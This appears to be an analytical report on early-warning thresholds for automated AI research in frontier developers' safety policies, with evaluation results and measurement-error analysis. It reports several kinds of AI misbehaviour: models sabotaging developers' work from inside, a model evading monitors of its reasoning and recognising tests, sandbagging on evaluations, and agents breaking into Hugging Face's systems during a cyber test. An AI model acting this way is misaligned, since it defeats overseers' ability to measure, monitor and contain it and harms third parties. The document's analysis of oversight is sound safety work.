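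The higher one, AI R&D-5, was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute for leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It got this figure by multiplying 4.2-fold growth in computation, a 2.8-fold gain from more efficient algorithms, and an informal guess of a 3-fold gain from improvements after training. Two years of such progress in one year would be roughly 1,000-fold growth (35²). If Anthropic observed or projected 1,000-fold growth in a year, it would need at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop theft by states.

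Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept the wording of the checkpoint and its three duties, and a model below the checkpoint still counted as below both research thresholds. But the preparation it called for now matched only part of what the thresholds required. Meeting the ASL-3 security standard early would cover the security that AI R&D-4 needed, but would leave Anthropic without the affirmative case and well short of ASL-4. In version 2.1, Anthropic also replaced a commitment to define the evaluations for each new safety level by the time models reached the level before it with a promise to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

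The mismatch became clearer in version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, which excluded insiders with sophisticated access from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. One of Anthropic's reasons, repeated in the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that the threats at AI R&D-4 generally come from AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside rather than from stolen weights. Anthropic now considered sabotage the main danger, and addressing it required monitoring and evidence about its models' goals. The checkpoint had required Anthropic to speed up its defences against theft, but not to start on either of these.

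On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The checkpoint evidently no longer gave an easy answer. Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed AI R&D-4, but it still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it launched the previous Opus model. The report was close to the affirmative case that would have been required for a model at AI R&D-4.

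Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, removed the checkpoint, which had been in force for just over sixteen months. Neither the checkpoint nor AI R&D-4 appears in the new version's table of thresholds, and the changelog entry for the rewrite does not mention the checkpoint's removal.

### One threshold for automated research

There was a good case for retiring the checkpoint, because current models had already passed it and it could no longer serve as an early warning. Anthropic did not replace it with a harder one. Version 3.0 had a single threshold for automated research, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A separate threshold covers misaligned systems with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage. This threshold now addresses much of the concern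 behind AI R&D-4, but it does not mark a step towards automated research.

Anthropic has since reworded the research threshold more than once. Under version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, it can be met in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate that it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

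The second route also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power, and that the trend seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. A doubled rate means two years' worth of progress in one year, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because that does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

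Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made progress far faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress slowed, keeping the overall pace constant, because the trend might simply continue. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

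Both routes are harder to test than the checkpoint was. The substitution route concerns an entire research staff, whereas AI R&D-4 concerned one junior employee. The acceleration route requires an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. As with Google DeepMind's acceleration level, Anthropic can measure the acceleration only after it has begun.

The words "or expects" partly make up for this, since they let Anthropic act on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so on 10 November, when it said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model,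 Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain.

A forecast can come early enough to be useful, but outsiders can do little to check it. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR called the threshold an "early warning threshold", although it is now the highest level for AI research in Anthropic's policy.

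Crossing the threshold does bring some obligations. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, at least one outside reviewer must examine the fuller version. The company also plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for signs of sabotage and other threats. No lower level triggers this work earlier.

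Version 3.0 of the policy introduced the remark that earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible". The remark is unchanged in version 3.4, the newest version on Anthropic's policy page as of 2 December 2026, and Anthropic has not yet added such a threshold.

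## Graded levels at OpenAI, in METR's template and in the EU code of practice

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has two levels for automated research. Reaching the lower one triggers its own duties, as does reaching a Tracked Capability Level at Google DeepMind. METR's template for smaller developers and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also attach duties to lower levels.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

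In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI graded models low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk. METR quotes OpenAI's explanation that "monitoring gradations of risk will enable us to get in front of escalating threats". OpenAI could release a model rated medium, so a medium rating served as a warning that the model might be close to high.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no operational part in the company's work. A model now reaches the high level if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the critical level if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it. The levels apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity,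 and "AI self-improvement", OpenAI's term for AI research automation.

| Level for AI self-improvement | When a model reaches it | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet the High standard of security controls |
| Critical | It is a superhuman research scientist, or it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |

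OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation. At Critical speed, that step would take about four weeks. OpenAI calls the superhuman scientist a leading indicator and the fivefold speed-up a lagging one.

OpenAI used to cover autonomous replication under "Model Autonomy", but version 2 made it a research category, which the company studies without setting thresholds. As a result, none of the three companies has a critical threshold for replication alone.

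### Whether High warns of Critical

In cybersecurity, a model at the High level is dangerous in itself, because it could automate attacks and greatly increase their number. OpenAI names no separate harm for High self-improvement, but writes that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate" at this point. High is therefore mainly an early-warning level for self-improvement. It is also a deadline, like Anthropic's checkpoint, because OpenAI writes that it must by then have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require.

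The size of the buffer between High and Critical is unknown. OpenAI defines High by the help each researcher gets and Critical by full automation or the pace of progress, and it gives no way to convert between them. The buffer could be large if a shortage of computing power held progress back even when every researcher had an excellent assistant, or small if a single new model took the company from assistants to full automation. "Significant progress" towards Critical safeguards is also hard to judge, because OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards.

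Some of the framework's other provisions apply earlier. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests, and a model that exceeds one may have reached High or Critical. An internal group of leaders then decides whether it has, or asks for deeper testing. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards without waiting for a formal decision. In June 2025, it announced such preparations as its models approached High in biology. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards during the development of any model it forecasts will reach Critical.

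These provisions matter more if the Critical level is triggered late, as *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues it would be. The paper estimates that the lagging indicator would let about three years' worth of progress accumulate before OpenAI had to stop, based on about seven months at five times the 2024 pace. Even if "several months" meant only three, that would be fifteen months' worth of progress. The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, could trigger earlier, but OpenAI has not said how it would recognise one.

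The same critique proposes halting when METR's measured time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. This rule would be clearer, but two months is about 350 working hours, and in May METR could reliably measure time horizons only up to 16 hours.

### The first High rating for self-improvement

None of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement. OpenAI first gave that rating in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, to GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet the threshold. OpenAI called Astra its first *externally released* model at this level, so an internal model may have reached it earlier. OpenAI has not rated any released model Critical for self-improvement.

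Two months before the rating, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday. This shows how heavily OpenAI's researchers relied on agents before any model was rated High. It does not show that the rating came late, because the figure measures how much the agents worked, not how much they helped, and an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer.

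The rating added little to OpenAI's formal duties. The only measure listed for High self-improvement is the High security standard. OpenAI already had to meet that standard for models rated High in biology or cybersecurity, including the GPT-5.6 models. GPT-6.2 Astra was also rated Critical in cybersecurity, which carries stricter requirements.

OpenAI reported strengthening its internal safety and security against misuse and unauthorised behaviour by the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for admitting the rating, but doubted that its monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most". OpenAI's own results give some grounds for that doubt. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested.

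The system card's table of contents lists separate sections on tests for High and for Critical in biology. For self-improvement, it lists tests for High and "additional informational assessments", but no tests for Critical. Now that a model has reached High, OpenAI needs a way to tell how far the next model is from Critical.

### About six months' warning in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the only domain in which OpenAI has gone from a High rating to a Critical one. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The observed warning time was therefore about six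 months to the first sign of Critical capability and between six and seven months to the formal rating.

OpenAI used some of that time well. It strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch, and for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that look for misuse in a model's internal activity. But it was not ready in August, when it had to pause work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. In April 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, still described the update as planned.

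The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The framework was only part of the reason. The two-week pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown in Astra's development to the framework's requirements.

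OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. OpenAI would probably have needed longer without the safeguards it had built since February. But some of the August work was basic, and OpenAI could have done it in the six months after the first High rating. Before August, it had monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools.

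In this episode, OpenAI applied "halt further development" by writing stricter controls, letting work that met them continue, and pausing the rest. The framework allows this because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate.

If self-improvement followed the same timetable, a model might approach Critical around May 2027. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, which would choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision, is March 2028, sixteen months after the High rating. The first date is weakly supported because it relies on a single interval from another domain, and the second is a target rather than a forecast. But both would leave less time after the High rating than the twenty months Anthropic took to introduce its ASL-3 protections after first describing them.

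### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

A small developer may not be able to afford dangerous-capability tests on every model, and if its models are well behind the leading ones, most of those tests would find nothing. METR therefore proposes cheap tests to determine when the expensive ones must begin.

The developer first sets a general capability threshold, using scores on common benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It then sets "pre-hazard thresholds", which are scores on easy-to-run tests related to particular dangers. For AI research, METR suggests LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8%, or a test of machine-learning engineering. METR leaves the pass marks blank but says they should be well below the scores of human experts and leading models from early 2024.

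A model must stay below every mark, and the developer must not have specifically trained it on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, stricter rules take effect immediately. A named employee tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company, and the developer begins a full evaluation for dangerous capabilities. It repeats the evaluation for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months.

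Before training a leading model further, the developer must also write a "safety case", an argument that the next round of training will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the required safeguards. An outside party must approve the safety case. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development until it can.

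A developer can set a pre-hazard threshold low because crossing it triggers only closer testing. This approach assumes that general ability rises before dangerous ability does. A model built narrowly for AI research could be an exception, so the programming test has its own pass mark. The reference scores date from early 2024, and a developer that adopted them today would probably exceed them with its first competitive model. Screening with these tests first would then save it very little work.

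### Tiers and safety margins in the EU code

The EU code, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code and with California law. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of those practices.

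Under the chapter, a developer defines "systemic risk tiers" for each major risk, including loss of human control. The tiers must be measurable and based on a model's capabilities, though they may also incorporate its tendencies or risk estimates. At least one tier must be above those the model has reached, so the developer always has a next level to watch for. The developer also describes in advance, in general terms, which safeguards each tier will require.

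The developer also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's own frameworks contain no comparable requirement to publish a date for the next level.

The code accounts for uncertainty with a safety margin instead of a separate alert threshold, so developers apply safeguards earlier rather than only planning them earlier. When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to show the model's full ability, and safeguards that may not work. Suppose a tier begins at 100 points and a model scores 90. If the developer judges that these uncertainties could amount to 15 points, it should treat the model as though it had reached the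 tier.

Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses. It might base them on elapsed time, training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model and with what tools. The code sets no numbers for the tiers, the margin or the spacing of these evaluations, so developers can comply with very different buffers, though each must justify its choices to the EU's AI Office.

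### The day a model reaches the lower level

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind only has to analyse it and plan a response. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI may not release it without safeguards against misuse, or deploy it internally on a large scale without safeguards against misaligned behaviour. A developer that follows METR's template must start dangerous-capability testing. Under the EU code, a developer whose model reaches a new tier must make sure the risk is acceptable before proceeding, most obviously by applying the safeguards it planned for that tier.

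Outsiders can check whether a company has carried out duties like these, which apply however seriously the company later decides to take the warning. The duties also make it more burdensome to admit that a model has reached the level, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. The High rating for self-improvement did not really test OpenAI's willingness to accept such a burden, because the security it required was already mandatory. METR's fixed scores leave less room for judgement, but the template lets the developer revise them with two weeks' internal review.

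## What the tests measure and how a score becomes a warning

Developers cannot directly measure how close a model is to replacing a research team, so they give it smaller tasks and decide, before or after testing, which results count as a warning. Google DeepMind's November 2025 assessment of Gemini 3 Pro is a good example because the company published the test, the scoring method and how it reasoned from the score to a conclusion, though not the score that would have counted as a warning.

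### Five research tasks and a 32-hour budget

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests on RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks that each take a person several hours. In one of them, Optimize LLM Foundry, the model has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. Google DeepMind left out two tasks that need internet access and tested Gemini 3 Pro on the other five.

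The model's budget for each task was 32 hours, split into 16 attempts of up to two hours each. To get error bars as well as a result, staff ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and took the best score in each sample. For a task called Scaling Law Experiment, they used the average instead, because the task hides the score from the model, so the model could not pick its best attempt.

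Taking the best of 16 attempts raises a model's score. A model that beats a human solution in 10% of attempts has about an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 tries (1 − 0.9¹⁶). This is sensible in a warning test, since anyone using a model for research can also run it many times and keep the best result, provided it is easy to tell which result is best. The attempts are separate and last two hours each, so the test gives no direct evidence about projects that need several days of continuous work.

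Google DeepMind expressed the scores relative to a human-written solution, so a score of 1 means the model matched that solution. Gemini 3 Pro performed about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on most tasks and scored roughly twice as high on Optimize LLM Foundry and Scaling Law Experiment. The company reported that the model's overall score was "substantially below the alert threshold" but did not give the threshold's value.

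Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published in February, put Gemini 3 Pro's average at 1.04, slightly better than the human solution but still far below the warning threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation, averaged 1.27 and also remained below the threshold. On Optimize LLM Foundry, it cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47. The human solution took 94 seconds, so Google DeepMind counted the model's result as double the human score. If the average weights the same five tasks equally, the model averaged about 1.09 on the other four, so one task can account for much of a model's lead over the human solution.

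A threshold well above 1 is reasonable because the tasks have clear goals, and matching one person's solution in the best of 16 attempts is much easier than doing a research team's job. But without knowing the threshold, outsiders cannot tell how close 1.27 was to it, or whether the company used the same value in both assessments.

### From a low score to no acceleration

Google DeepMind used the RE-Bench result to conclude that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of its critical levels for AI research, automation and acceleration. It left part of the argument unstated, but the full reasoning appears to be:

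1. RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what AI researchers do.
2. A model that could fully automate a research team's work would do very well on that part.
3. Gemini 3 Pro scored substantially below the alert threshold, so it could not automate a team's work.
4. A model this far from automating research is not yet capable of substantially accelerating AI progress.

The stronger conclusion, about automation, rules out the dangerous ability based on a low score on easier tasks. This reasoning holds only if testers draw out the model's full ability and the model does not deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. Developers have started to check for sandbagging, and Anthropic did so when it assessed Claude Opus 4.

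The conclusion about acceleration is harder to draw, because a model can speed up research a great deal without automating all of it. Suppose researchers spend 60% of their time writing code and running experiments, and the rest deciding what to try and interpreting results. If a model makes the coding and experiments ten times faster and doesn't help with anything else, the whole job takes 46% as long as before (0.4 + 0.06). The team works more than twice as fast, even though the model cannot replace it. A shortage of computing power might still keep overall progress from doubling, but Google DeepMind's test does not measure that.

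Google DeepMind wrote that automation and acceleration "would likely appear together". That allows for exceptions, which is one reason to have a critical level for each. The company's argument for ruling out acceleration depends on low scores on a test that covers only some of a researcher's work. The argument is convincing for a model that mostly fails at research tasks lasting a few hours, since such a model could hardly make a research team much faster. It is less convincing for a model that averages 1.04, and weaker still at 1.27, because a model with either score already matches or beats a person's solution in part of the job.

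As scores rise, the test gradually stops supporting either conclusion. A high score would not show that a model can automate research, because the tasks leave out so much of the work. A score somewhat below the alert threshold would not rule out acceleration, because useful help with part of the work may be enough. The company nonetheless referred to a single alert threshold for both critical levels. A threshold high enough to signal automation may trigger too late to warn of acceleration. A lower one would warn of acceleration earlier but produce more false alarms about automation.

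Developers must also run the test on a new model for its score to serve as a warning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a safety summary from May, reports no new test of AI research. The company judged that the model had made no material gains relevant to severe risks since Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it relied on the older model's results. It also wrote that Gemini 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding". On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming work at a command line, the new model scored 76.2%, up from 70.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind did run extra tests in cybersecurity, where earlier models had already reached an alert threshold. No earlier model had reached one in AI research.

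### Anthropic's task suites and staff surveys

Anthropic's 2023 policy included five sample tasks. Anthropic later used a suite of software tasks to test for the checkpoint and a suite of AI research tasks to test for the thresholds above it.

A model may become a very good programmer before it can run a research project. Separate software and research tests can show this, which is an advantage over Google DeepMind's use of one RE-Bench average. Because the suites have pass marks, staff can also decide what counts as a warning before they see a new model's results. Once models exceeded those marks, Anthropic relied more on its staff's judgement, including surveys of people who used the models for research.

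Evaluators can use a survey to ask directly about the ability a threshold names, such as whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the ability named in AI R&D-4. Researchers who have used a model for several weeks will have seen whether it notices a flawed experiment, asks for help at the right time, and remembers the purpose of a project. Short, automatically scored tasks reveal little about these abilities.

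Surveys work better for ruling out this kind of replacement than for measuring how close it is. If no experienced user thinks a model could do a junior colleague's job, that is good evidence that it cannot. If a fifth think it could, those users may have noticed something the others missed, may use the model for easier work, or may think less of junior researchers. The company has to decide how to interpret such a split, preferably before it sees the answers.

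Staff can also report how much faster they work with a model, but these reports are weak evidence of how much faster AI is progressing. People may misjudge the time they save, or spend it on less valuable experiments. Staff also need to use a model for a while before they can judge it, so a survey gives a later warning than a test done during training.

The surveys let Anthropic assess models beyond the limit of its automated tests, but they had no obvious score at which the company would have to act.

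### When a test stops distinguishing between models

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish a better model from a slightly worse one, so it can't provide further warning. If a model solves 95 of 100 problems, its successor can gain only five points, even if it is far more capable. A warning level can also stop being useful before the test is saturated. Once every new model exceeds that level, exceeding it no longer helps staff judge how far a model is from the critical level, although scores may still be rising.

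Google DeepMind expected its existing set of cybersecurity challenges to become inadequate, so it worked with an outside firm on 13 harder ones, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the existing set, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, which took it above the alert threshold. It solved none of the 13 harder ones from start to finish, which helped Google DeepMind conclude that the model was below the critical level.

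The new challenges made it possible to rule out the critical level again, but a score of zero shows little about how far the model is from that level. Suppose an attack has five independent stages and a model gets 200 attempts. With a 20% chance of success at each stage, it has about a 6% chance of completing the attack at least once. At 40% per stage, the chance is about 87%. A model whose success rate at each stage doubled between two tests could therefore go from almost certain failure to probable success, with no sign of this in the earlier score.

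Researchers can get earlier notice by measuring partial progress. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk given soon after Google DeepMind published its first framework, one of the company's researchers said very little work had been done on estimating how long it would be before a model triggered a test. The researcher's team had begun to measure how much help a model needed to finish a task it could not do alone. The team divided tasks into smaller steps, let a person choose the best of several actions the model suggested, or calculated how likely the model was to produce a person's successful solution.

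All three approaches can give a result in bits, a unit of information. A person who picks one of eight equally likely suggestions gives the model three bits of help, because 2³ is 8. If a task took 30 bits of help with one model and 15 with the next, the newer model is closer to completing it alone, even though both still fail without help. Staff could plot the falling number of bits and estimate when it will reach zero. The estimate could be wrong if progress sped up or the last few decisions were the hardest, but it would give more notice than a series of zero scores on the unaided task.

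The researcher also warned that the company's tests at the time measured abilities well short of those that would justify drastic action. Passing a test of simple training runs, for example, is a long way from automating a laboratory. This gap is useful for an early warning, provided that the developer has harder tests to use next.

### Thresholds that only the outcome can confirm

Even with harder tests, the critical thresholds for acceleration give no advance notice, because a developer can observe an acceleration only after it has begun. Unless the developer acts on a forecast, as Anthropic's policy allows, all the notice has to come from the early-warning level.

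Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles in March, and the company needs six months of results to distinguish this from ordinary variation. By the time it confirms the acceleration in September, AI has advanced as much as it would have in a year at the old pace. If the safeguards then take five months to build, another ten months' worth of progress arrives before they are ready. To have them in place by March, the company would have needed a warning by the previous October, five months before the acceleration began.

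A lower threshold on the same scale, such as a 25% increase in the pace of progress, does not help much as a warning that a doubling might follow. A small increase is harder to detect than a large one, so the company might need even longer to confirm it. The company therefore has to base the warning on something that changes earlier, such as test scores or the amount of research work that models do.

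Developers have little evidence for choosing the right score. Google DeepMind described its scenarios for AI research as abstract, uncertain and lacking historical data. It set the critical levels by overall judgement, without modelling the scenarios' consequences numerically. The company can use RE-Bench to see that a new model is better than the last one, but not whether acceleration begins at a score of 1.3, 2 or 5. More precise scoring would not fix this, because developers do not know how scores relate to the pace of progress.

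By October 2026, Google DeepMind was also looking at the research itself. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but found that models were automating some components of the work, with people still involved. The finding about components is more useful as an early warning, because models can take over parts of the work before the overall pace changes much.

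Overall speed can still rise abruptly when models take over the last slow part of the work. In the earlier example, making 60% of the work ten times faster makes a team about 2.2 times faster overall. Making the remaining 40% ten times faster too makes the team ten times faster. A company that watched only its overall output could mistake the period before that jump for evidence that automation has little effect. To use components as a warning, it would need to know which ones still hold progress back and how well its newest models do them.

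### Measuring the choice of experiments

One such component is deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results, an ability the paper calls experimental research taste. Most tests of AI research combine this ability with programming, so a model can score well by writing code quickly even if its ideas are ordinary.

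TasteVal separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at coding them. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The model then chooses the next experiment. Human experts used the same coding agent, so their own programming skill neither helped nor hurt them. The eight tasks included selecting training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and had to finish within 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

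The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computation the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computation the model needed. If the expert needed 20 hours of computation and the model needed ten, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

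The test has several protections against saturation. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks where the best possible score is far above what the experts achieved, and they keep the tasks secret so that models cannot train on them. The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how closely the tasks resemble the work of a leading laboratory. They compare new models with recent ones as well as with the experts, so the measure can keep rising after models overtake people. If one model is twice as efficient as the experts and its successor is 1.5 times as efficient as that model, the successor gets a multiplier of 3.

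This approach could also warn of a general acceleration before it happens, because more efficient experiments are one possible cause of such an acceleration. For example, a developer could set an alert at a multiplier of 4. At the recent rate of improvement, models would go from 2.3 to 4 in about two and a half months, less than half the six months that Anthropic once allowed between full assessments.

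A multiplier of 2.3 does not mean that AI progress is 2.3 times as fast. TasteVal gives the model a problem, but researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving. It runs one experiment at a time on one chip, while large developers run many in parallel at far greater scale. Its tasks can also be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and validation data on four tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had been able to see their validation scores.

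The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computation and measured only the quality of the final result relative to the expert's, they found that model performance had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The compute multiplier was doubling almost five times as fast, which someone who followed only these results would have missed. Efficiency is probably the better warning if computing power limits research, because a model that needs fewer experiments relieves that limit. The quality of the final result matters more if progress depends on finding solutions that people have not found, whatever resources they used.

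Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas, using another model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None had a structural component that was new to the literature, and most of the more efficient attempts combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no such invention either, and about 72% of them also combined existing methods. Because originality did not distinguish the models from the experts under these time limits, its absence may not mean that models are still far from automating research.

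The experts had a clearer advantage in judging whether an improvement was real. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A model with this weakness can make fast progress when scoring is precise, but may pursue false leads in research with noisy results.

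A model that predicts the results of experiments well can skip many of them, so better prediction is another possible early sign of faster research, though a slower-moving one. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on 1,173 experiments and compared their errors with those of a simple rule, which was to expect the same score as last time. The best models had closed about half the gap between that rule's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Opus 5.5 overtook the experts in efficiency long before prediction approached its limit, so a developer that waited for good predictions would have missed that change.

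On tasks like these, models already seem to meet the cost requirement in Google DeepMind's automation level. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computation, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including salary. If a model could do the rest of a research team's work as well as it does these tasks, cost probably wouldn't delay its use.

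## How much buffer measurement error requires

Even a well-chosen test can give a misleading score because of random error or bias. Random error varies when the developer repeats the test with different tasks or new attempts. It can raise or lower a score, and it shrinks as the developer adds tasks and attempts. Bias shifts scores in the same direction every time. For example, testers will consistently underestimate models if they give the models poor tools, and overestimate them if the test is easier than real work.

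Suppose a developer sets its early-warning level exactly at the critical threshold, and its test has random error but no bias. A model that has just reached the threshold then has an even chance of scoring below it and triggering no warning. Part of the buffer exists to prevent this, and that part must be larger when the test's errors are larger.

### Random error in published time horizons

METR publishes a 95% interval with each time horizon, calculating the interval by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its own tasks and attempts, recalculates the horizon for each sample, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. A METR researcher cautioned in January that these intervals had usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction and were widening as models neared the limit of what the tasks could measure (METR 2026). The researcher could not say whether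 the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The table gives METR's revised figures for three models and a figure from Planned Obsolescence for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column shows how many doublings the upper limit is above the estimate. The upper limit matters most for a warning because the danger is that a model is more capable than its score suggests.

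| Model | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Estimate to upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 0.7 doublings |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 1.2 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 1.2 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.5 doublings |

Anthropic released the two Claude models only two and a half months apart, yet the uncertainty doubled, because METR had few tasks hard enough to show where Opus 4.6 stops succeeding.

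Adding tasks narrows the interval. When METR raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. A developer relying on that test could have shrunk its buffer by almost one doubling. However, METR measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

Repeating the same tasks reduces measurement error much less than adding new ones. Suppose a model's true success rates on 20 long tasks have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and luck adds a standard deviation of 30 points to each attempt. With six attempts per task, the standard error of the average score is √(0.4²/20 + 0.3²/120), or about 9.4 points. Sixty attempts per task would lower it only to 9.0 points, while four times as many tasks, with six attempts each, would lower it to about 4.7.

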